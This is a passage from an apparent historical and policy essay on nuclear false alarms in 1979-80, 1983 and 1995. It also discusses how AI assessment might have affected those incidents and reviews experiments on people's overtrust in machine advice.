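Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, none carrying nuclear weapons, and the president's airborne command post had left Andrews Air Force Base without him. The State Department told the U.S. Mission to NATO in a telegram that the fighters had launched because of an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who later studied these accidents, found that there had been no earlier alert.

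Sources disagree about how far the nuclear forces reacted. Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he was writing in a top-secret document within two weeks of the event, so his account is probably more reliable.

Brzezinski's deputy called the memorandum "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened, according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Carter wrote to Brown that the incident "should have been reported to me immediately".

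### The Soviet complaint

Moscow learned of the alarm from the American press, if not earlier. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, Leonid Brezhnev expressed concern that American equipment had mistakenly signalled a nuclear attack. He called the alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". He also objected that reportedly nobody had informed the president or the secretary of defense, a complaint similar to Carter's.

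In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the opening of a propaganda campaign. NATO was about to decide on new missiles for Western Europe, and he thought Moscow wanted to turn the public against them. The Soviets probably did see an opportunity, but their worry could still have been real. Two years later the KGB began sending its residencies lists of signs of an American attack.

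In its December reply, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its nuclear forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He did not think Washington could fault the Soviets for worrying, because false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and he thought American officials handled them complacently.

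Brown had assured Carter that the incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice in two days in March 1980. On 5 March the computer of a new radar on the West Coast processed a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly. This time a general was watching each test, and staff recognised the errors at once. The new precautions had failed to keep test data out, but they gave staff good reason to disbelieve it.

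### The chip that turned zeros into twos

On 28 May 1980, the warning display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's display briefly showed 9,000. Like the other faults that year, this one had nothing to do with tests. Nobody took any alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later the false figures returned and lasted longer. The timeline below combines Brown's report to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) with a NORAD chronology (National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*) and starts at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June.

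| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference; its screen then shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
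| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon opens a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The errors came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared the messages. It replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random and in different places for different posts.

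NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Its staff also could not see what the computer was sending out. When SAC telephoned to ask about the attack, NORAD replied that it had no sign of a launch, and neither side could tell why they disagreed.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical order, and the posts' displays showed different attacks. SAC could check a report of submarine-launched missiles against satellite and radar data that it received directly. For land-based missiles it received satellite data directly, but radar data came only through NORAD. If an enemy had first damaged the satellites, SAC could have checked the second false attack independently only by telephone.

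SAC's crews ran to their aircraft because the duty officer had standing instructions to alert them at any indication of attack, whether or not he believed it. Hart and Goldwater defended the rule because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and starting their engines does not commit anyone to war. They were right that a needless alert was a small burden compared with losing the bombers, but the rule also meant that a computer error could set part of the nuclear force in motion without anyone making a mistake.

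The threat assessment conference is harder to defend, because NORAD had already assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered protective measures, so the Pacific Command's aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

On 6 June the error recurred while NORAD was running its computers as it had three days earlier to try to reproduce the fault. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup centre's showed 2,020. The software NORAD had installed to catch the error failed. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the incident never reached a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).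 SAC's officers had good reason to suspect the display, but the rule had not changed, and SAC again sent its crews to the bombers. It did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

The official explanation was never complete. Stray twos explain the counts of 200 and 2,020 but do not obviously explain the count of 9,000. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

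One famous story about these alerts probably dates from June 1980. Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no attack. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. Gates places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alert, as does the figure of 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros, but the figure of 250 does not.

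### What the Pentagon repaired

Most of the repairs made it easier to notice when machines showed different things. NORAD changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack warning, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. The command posts kept a telephone line open at all times, which would permit "even more prompt override" of a false computer warning, according to a fact sheet attached to Brzezinski's *Missile Warning Incident*.

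Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short code from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a fault in transmission changes a 0 to a 2, the codes will almost certainly differ. The check does not catch errors introduced before the first code is calculated, so NORAD added a program that followed each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.

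SAC also changed its rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. This made a false alert less likely, but it could delay the bombers in a real attack.

The separate test facility that NORAD had failed to get before 1979 began operating in September 1980. Hart and Goldwater blamed much of the trouble with the computers on purchasing rules that treated warning computers like military payroll computers. The system in use in 1980 was designed in 1968 but entered service only in 1979. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, had also been concerned that the Pentagon's standard command computers lacked the capacity NORAD needed, according to the National Security Archive, and new chips would not have solved that problem.

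### Safeguards or luck?

Brown did not expect the repairs to end false warnings. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he advised Carter that they were virtually inevitable. In his own words, "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". He relied instead on the people who read the data, and promised that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action. He also told Carter privately that the June incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious".

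Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June, because people had recognized the machines' errors. In a State Department memorandum, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Reginald Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct part in any decision to retaliate. The record supports them in an important respect, because the sensors and the NORAD computers were separate sources of information that officers compared, and no false warning led to a conference with the president.

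Sagan was less reassured, arguing that the same errors could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been worse. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that a few test launches had, on their own, lasted long enough or looked unusual enough for Strategic Air Command to alert its crews.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely such a coincidence was. Suppose that the detections behind the 147 conferences on possible threats came at random times over those 18 months, which had 547 days of 1,440 minutes each. The chance of one beginning during a given eight-minute false alarm would be

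$$\frac{147}{547 \times 1{,}440} \times 8 \approx 0.0015$$

or about 1 in 670. That is reassuring for an ordinary day. In a crisis the detections would not come at random, because both sides would be moving forces and holding exercises, and officers would be repositioning sensors to watch them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that US-Soviet relations were fairly calm in November 1979, which made officers sceptical of the warning from the beginning. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, yet officers again rejected the warning. However, the false attack in June was much less convincing than the realistic one in November. Officers therefore never had to judge a realistic false attack during a crisis, when, by Bayes' rule, the same evidence would have made a real attack seem more probable.

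Four threat assessment conferences are weak evidence of how the next would go. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of wrongly becoming a missile attack conference, there would still have been a 41% chance that none did ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). Even a missile attack conference would not have meant a launch, because the president would still have had to order one. The safeguards worked in these cases, but the cases cannot establish how often they would fail under worse conditions.

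American officers also could not control how the Soviets responded to an American alert. In June 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and raise their own in response. A defence official said he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

Repeated false alarms could also lead officers to dismiss a real one. Brown wanted to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers decided that the June warning was false. An enemy able to feed nonsense into the displays could have exploited that confusion, so training officers to distrust strange numbers would not have fully solved the problem.

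### The same data with AI in the chain

An AI system assessing the warning data for officers in June 1980 could have immediately spotted the contradiction between NORAD's messages and the direct sensor data, if it had access to both. A very simple program could have done the same, and SAC's new rule achieved it by having the duty officer look at two displays.

If the system had received only NORAD's messages, it might have made the error harder to see. The false data at SAC showed submarine-launched missiles first and land-based ones six minutes later, the order in which Hart and Goldwater expected the radars to detect a real combined attack. Software designed to find the most plausible pattern in messy data could have discarded the odd values and presented a coherent account of a Soviet first strike. If every command post had received this account, officers would not have seen the absurd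 numbers or noticed that their screens disagreed. They could still have seen that the sensors had detected no missiles, provided that somebody had kept the raw data on display.

The telephone call to NORAD was useful in 1980 because NORAD's staff could say what their satellites and radars had detected. It might have helped less if the staff had been relying on the same AI assessment as the callers and could not trace how the system had reached it, since they could then only have repeated the assessment.

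Even a perfect AI system at NORAD would not have prevented the error, because the chip corrupted the messages after the analysis. If the messages had carried a two-digit probability of attack instead of a missile count, a stray 2 could have turned 00% into 20%. An officer would have found that much easier to believe than a report of 220 missile impacts that no one had noticed.

The November 1979 data would have been a harder test for an AI system. The data on NORAD's screens that day came from a simulation, and developers would have to train such a system mainly on simulations because there are no real attacks to use. A system trained on similar scenarios might have classified the data as an attack with high confidence, unless it also gave enough weight to the satellites and radars that had detected nothing.

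## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, screens in a bunker south of Moscow wrongly showed that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Sunlight had probably set off the sensor on a Soviet satellite, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a real rocket rising from Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but its path resembled that of an American missile. Research on Soviet and Russian launch procedures makes it unlikely that either event nearly started a nuclear war, although popular accounts say both did.

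### How the satellites watched for launches

The satellites were part of a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Each carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across and an infrared sensor to detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Smaller telescopes sent the operators a wide-angle picture as a second check. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes the design in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002).

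American warning satellites look down at the Earth's surface. The Oko satellites watched the missile fields at a grazing angle, so a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would appear as a bright spot against the blackness of space. Forden adds in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this angle should have reduced false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach a satellite, and the air would absorb much of it.

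Soviet engineers also had practical reasons for this choice. They lacked sensors good enough to distinguish a missile's exhaust from the bright surface of the Earth. A satellite stationed high above the United States would have been out of sight of ground stations on Soviet territory. The early satellites also wore out within about two years, so it made little sense to pay for the more expensive launches that such an orbit required.

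Each Soviet early-warning satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit that climbed to almost 40,000 km. It could watch the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch the same fields at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all. By Podvig's count, seven were working in September 1983.

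Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected off high clouds probably caused the 1983 alarm. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit when it came into line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox, high clouds could have acted as mirrors and sent a much stronger beam towards the satellite, with less air in the way to absorb it. The computer would have counted new launches as different clouds caught the light. The researchers call this a guess because it depends on high clouds having been over Montana that day, but it fits the reported finding of the Soviet investigators, who blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

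The system already had a poor record. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Until 1983 the satellites also carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites. The military nevertheless accepted the system for full service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm.

### What Petrov saw and what he reported

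Petrov had been proud of his posting. He recalled in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) that he was "working with the latest technology". In a *TIME* interview quoted by the AI Incident Database, he said that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms.

When the siren sounded, a red screen lit up with the word "launch", and the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the display changed to "missile strike", Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see a launch in the satellite picture. Petrov told the command centre above him that the alarm was false, although he thought there was only an even chance that he was right.

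Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites three reasons Petrov had for doubting the alarm, drawn from his account to the journalist David Hoffman. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, he expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. In other interviews he mentioned the lack of radar confirmation, and said he was suspicious because such a strong alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks.

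The small number of missiles was good evidence. With the detector in the earlier example, an alarm during a severe crisis meant a 91% chance of attack, or odds of 10 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, but that 90% of false alarms would show so few. An alarm showing five missiles would then give odds of

$$10 \times \frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 0.11$$

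or about a 10% chance of attack. But the same reasoning could have misled Petrov if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, because the odds would have risen to $10 \times 0.99/0.10 = 99$, a 99% chance of attack. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake in that case.

The lack of radar confirmation was much weaker evidence at the time. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact, roughly halfway through their flight from Montana. Petrov made up his mind after about five minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. At that point the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

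Petrov gave these interviews long after the event, and they are not always consistent. He told *TIME* that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. But in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about that and had to decide how far to trust the computer.

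### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

Petrov's centre was responsible for judging whether warnings like this one were valid, and he did that job. The BBC's article says that he decided not to report the missiles but telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. He could not have hidden the alarm, because the computer had already passed it up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. The popular story that he broke the rules by keeping the alarm to himself is therefore wrong.

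Petrov may have broken a narrower rule. By his own account, his instructions required him to base his decision on the computer's readings, and he also weighed other evidence. His superiors reprimanded him only for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted to blame him to avoid admitting that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

He also said that if he had reported a real attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". Even so, his report could not have launched anything by itself. Podvig reconstructs the steps that would have followed:

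| Step | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces passed the warning to the General Staff |
| 2 | The General Staff validated it and set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff |
| 3 | The leaders issued a "preliminary command", which allowed the communication links to carry a launch order |
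| 4 | The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| 5 | The leaders decided whether to order a launch |

On this account, the false alarm could at worst have led to the preliminary command. That would still have weakened the safeguards by also authorising a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and found that the leadership was gone. But sunlight on clouds could not have met those conditions. Podvig concludes that people have "somewhat exaggerated" the danger. In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he argues that the popular story wrongly assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, also says that the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation.

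Other writers see a greater danger. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the alarm could very easily have led to retaliation because the two sides deeply distrusted each other and kept their weapons on near hair-trigger alert. Blair, too, believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet policy. Podvig describes the procedures in more detail, but he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available. He also accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning, and that in the early 1980s the military was preparing to retaliate during any attack. In 2000 he and his co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous".

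Petrov's superiors had seen false alarms before. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while showing the system to a senior party official, ran the computer in training mode without telling headquarters. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a computer treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real. No one began the procedure for retaliation after either alarm.

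These cases support Podvig's view that senior officers would have recognised the 1983 alarm as false without Petrov's help. They also show how much depended on a willingness to wait, since a state that launched on warning could probably not have been stopped with only seven minutes left before impact. Petrov's report made the right conclusion easier to reach, but it was probably not the only thing preventing a war.

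### Could a program have made his judgement?

Most of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm would be easy to write as rules, although people often tell the story to show that a machine could not have done what he did. A program could treat any attack of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful, compare the infrared signal with the telescope picture, wait until the radars had time to detect something, and give less weight to equipment in its first year of service. Soviet engineers reduced the problem by adding a satellite in geostationary orbit, which watched the missile fields from a second angle from 1984, and by later changing the hardware and software to filter out reflections.

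The doubt that made Petrov look for other evidence is harder to program. The computer's rating of "highest" meant only that the signal had passed its own checks. Sunlight reflected off clouds could pass all 28 or 29 checks if the designers had not anticipated it. The rating was therefore justified only if the designers had thought of everything that could look like a launch, and Petrov suspected that they had not.

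Suppose that the computer is 99.99% confident in an attack, but the operator thinks there is an even chance that its reading is meaningless. If the reading is meaningless, an attack is very unlikely. The overall chance of attack is then about

$$0.5 \times 0.9999 + 0.5 \times 0 \approx 0.5$$

which happens to match Petrov's estimate. Raising the computer's confidence to 99.9999% would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the computer works.

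A second program could make such an estimate, for example from the satellites' record of failures. But somebody would have to decide to build it, and it would have little data on faults that had never happened. Petrov also had to guess. The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that somebody or something outside the warning system has to assess whether the system can be trusted.

The case also casts doubt on relying on human judgement, because the assessment that night may have depended on who was on duty. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

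### The rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya. It flew north and reached an altitude of 1,453 km, according to US European Command. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. The rocket was much larger than any that scientists had launched from Andøya before, and it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* explains that Russian officers had long worried that an attack might begin with a single Trident exploding high in the atmosphere to blind their radars and hide the main attack.

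Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar crew, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) includes a Russian newspaper's claim that the notice gave the place of the launch but not the time, which depended on the weather. Norway later changed its notification procedure.

What happened in Moscow is less certain. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had intercepted the rocket, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences in the area. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, to speak to the defence minister and the generals while they tracked the rocket. This nuclear briefcase, known as Cheget, connects the president to the conference call and can transmit the preliminary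 command, but it cannot fire missiles directly.

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the 1995 incident the "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Some accounts from 2013 and 2018 say that officers offered Yeltsin the option of retaliating or even advised it. Dvorkin, however, saw no danger, "none at all". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert automatically reached Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly not the crews at the missile bases. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "not a full strategic alert" but some greater "strategic inquisitiveness".

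Podvig rates the danger of the 1995 incident at three out of ten. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have reached the top of the chain of command. He now doubts that it reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that aides staged the scene with the briefcase a day later. He bases this partly on a 2014 message from Blair, who generally took the risk of accidental war very seriously.

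Two days after the launch, the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin was using the incident to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was damaging its military reputation. Officers in the warning services also stood to gain from the incident, because they were resisting a plan to put them under the missile forces. These motives do not prove that Yeltsin invented the story, and it is unclear when he used the briefcase. But Podvig knows of no account in which the leaders issued the preliminary command, so even a genuine briefcase alert would have left Russia at least two steps from a launch.

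Russia's satellites should also have reassured its leaders. In January 1995 they covered the American missile fields continuously, and Forden argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack. But the Oko satellites could not detect missiles launched at sea, so they could rule out only an attack from American territory. A few newer satellites, still experimental, could also monitor parts of the Atlantic.

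### A false detection and a wrong interpretation

In 1983 the Soviet satellite system gave a false alarm, reporting launches that had not happened. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, but it was misinterpreted as a possible attack. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Podvig lists false alarms and the misinterpretation of warning data as separate ways an accidental launch could happen.

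These errors need different remedies. A second, independent sensor can expose a false detection. The radars would have done so in 1983, and satellites and radars did so during the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980. In 1995 a second radar would only have confirmed that the rocket was real. The crew needed to know who had launched it and why, which Norway had already stated in its notice.

Petrov's assumption that a real attack would be large would also have been less reliable in 1995. Nobody would try to destroy the Soviet Union with five missiles, but an attacker could blind Russia's radars with one.

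The political mood affected how people judged both events. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that leaders may be more willing to launch on apparent signs of attack when they are in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all American attacks would begin with a missile fired from the seas near Norway to blind Russian radar, and that an unexplained rocket follows such a path on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Seeing one would multiply the odds of attack by 5,000. If Russian leaders had put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 10 million, it would rise to only about 0.05%. If they had started from 1 in 10,000, it would rise to about 33%. A crew that had read Norway's notice would expect the rocket whether or not an attack was coming, so seeing it would hardly change the odds.

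Relations were much better in 1995 than in 1983, and by most accounts Russian officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was harmless. In 1983 Petrov still considered a sudden attack unlikely, but his most senior superiors had been telling the KGB for more than two years to search for signs of one. They would probably have started from a higher estimate of the danger.

Russia may now be less willing to wait than the Soviet Union was. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. Russia has also replaced the Oko satellites. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning*,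 four of the new ones may have been working in January 2026. Four are enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but detecting launches reliably would probably take ten.

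## Experiments on whether people trust machine advice too much

Experimenters have measured how often people follow bad advice from a machine, mostly in tasks much simpler than nuclear warning. In one experiment on identifying aircraft, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. In another experiment, participants who could not check the advice usually deferred to a machine that disagreed with them at random. A leader reading a computer's estimate of what an enemy intends is in a position closer to that of the second group.

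### The aircraft test

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They ran the survey in 2022 and published the results in a journal in 2024.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. A guide showed them how to tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback, then judged ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each of these ten.

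In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Participants could keep their first answer or change it. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so every adviser was right about half the time, however the text described it.

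The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a little background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. In their reading, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

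The switching rates alone do not establish this, because they count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. They also show that the least knowledgeable people followed the AI more often than the most knowledgeable, which does not suggest aversion. There is better evidence among people who had done badly in practice. The share of their changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which suggests that the better informed looked at the picture again before deferring to the AI. But the sample included few real experts. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a knowledge scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people got both knowledge questions completely right. The rise in trust at low levels of knowledge is therefore better supported than the fall at high levels.

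Confidence in the task also affected how often participants changed their answers. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. They also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. A human analyst described as well tested was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in training, people preferred the AI.

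On average, participants got 53% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser described as extensively tested, so some of this switching was a sensible response to a misleading description.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to West Point cadets, who will become army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

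| What participants did | Cadets | Civilians | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easier rounds with any AI advice |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easier rounds with any AI advice |
| Switched when the adviser was "well tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% | All rounds with such an adviser, AI or human |
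| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% | All rounds with such an adviser, AI or human |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour. About half of the AI's recommendations were right, and leaving out those rounds, in which there was no wrong advice to follow, roughly doubles the rates. The 8.3% and 18.2% are therefore better measures of how often bad advice caused a mistake. The rate was higher still among participants who had first chosen the right answer, because the other rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them.

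The third row, the paper's measure of algorithm aversion (the rejection of good machine advice), is misleading. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the percentages are based on 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, which match the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. When there are only two choices, advice that is right or wrong at random will disagree with about half of first answers, so counting only disagreements would have given totals about half as large. The "rejections" must therefore include many rounds in which the participant's first answer was right, the AI's advice matched it, and the participant kept it.

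A rough calculation suggests that cadets and civilians could differ greatly in aversion despite their nearly identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1%. If half the advice was right, cadets kept their first answers in about 89 of every 100 rounds with right advice, and civilians in about 90. Suppose also that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets scored 77% and civilians 52%. Cadets would then have needed correcting in 23 of the 100 rounds and accepted the correction in 11, while civilians would have needed it in 48 and accepted it in 10. On these figures, cadets refused about half of the corrections they needed and civilians about four-fifths. The cadet estimate is especially uncertain, because a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change it a lot.

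For the same reason, the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is unreliable. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The switching rates in the last two rows should also be treated with caution, because the paper's summary tables list overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference.

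The finding that cadets made fewer mistakes on wrong advice is better supported, although it is based on only 20 such mistakes by cadets. The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference. Cadets knew more about AI than civilians and were more sceptical of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of civilians. But AI background, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds did not predict mistakes once the researchers accounted for whether participants were cadets.

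Something other than training may have protected the cadets from over-reliance. West Point chooses its students carefully, and people used to taking tests may have looked at the pictures more closely. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before many people had used modern chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap made little difference because the task had not changed, but they accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

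Cadets switched almost twice as often when the text said the adviser had been tested extensively, while the description of testing made little difference to civilians. Taking account of testing is good practice if the description is true, but in this experiment it was false, so doing so made the cadets more likely to follow worthless advice.

### When nobody can check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice when they cannot check it. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight pictures of places, each for less than a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion,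 and participants could change their answers before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

The robot disagreed with participants in half the rounds, chosen at random. In the first experiment, with 135 participants from a university, people reversed their identifications in 58% of disagreements. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed them in 67%. Their first answers were right 72% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but accuracy fell to 54% and 41% after the robot disagreed. The robot had warned in its introduction that it could make mistakes. Making it look more human had little effect, and even a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box changed most people's minds.

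These rates exceed the 25% peak in the aircraft survey by less than it seems, because the denominators differ. Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person. If people switched only when the AI disagreed, as was nearly always the case in the robot experiments, then switching in 25% of all rounds would mean switching in about half of the rounds with a disagreement.

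Participants also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so wasn't evidence that they were right. The VRYAN score may have similarly raised the confidence of KGB officers who already believed that the Soviet Union was in danger. An experiment that counts only changed answers would miss this kind of reliance.

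The participants were not soldiers or intelligence analysts, and the task did not resemble real targeting. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they see the machine's advice. That may help, but participants in both the robot and aircraft experiments had already committed to an answer, and many still changed it.

### Experts and accurate machines

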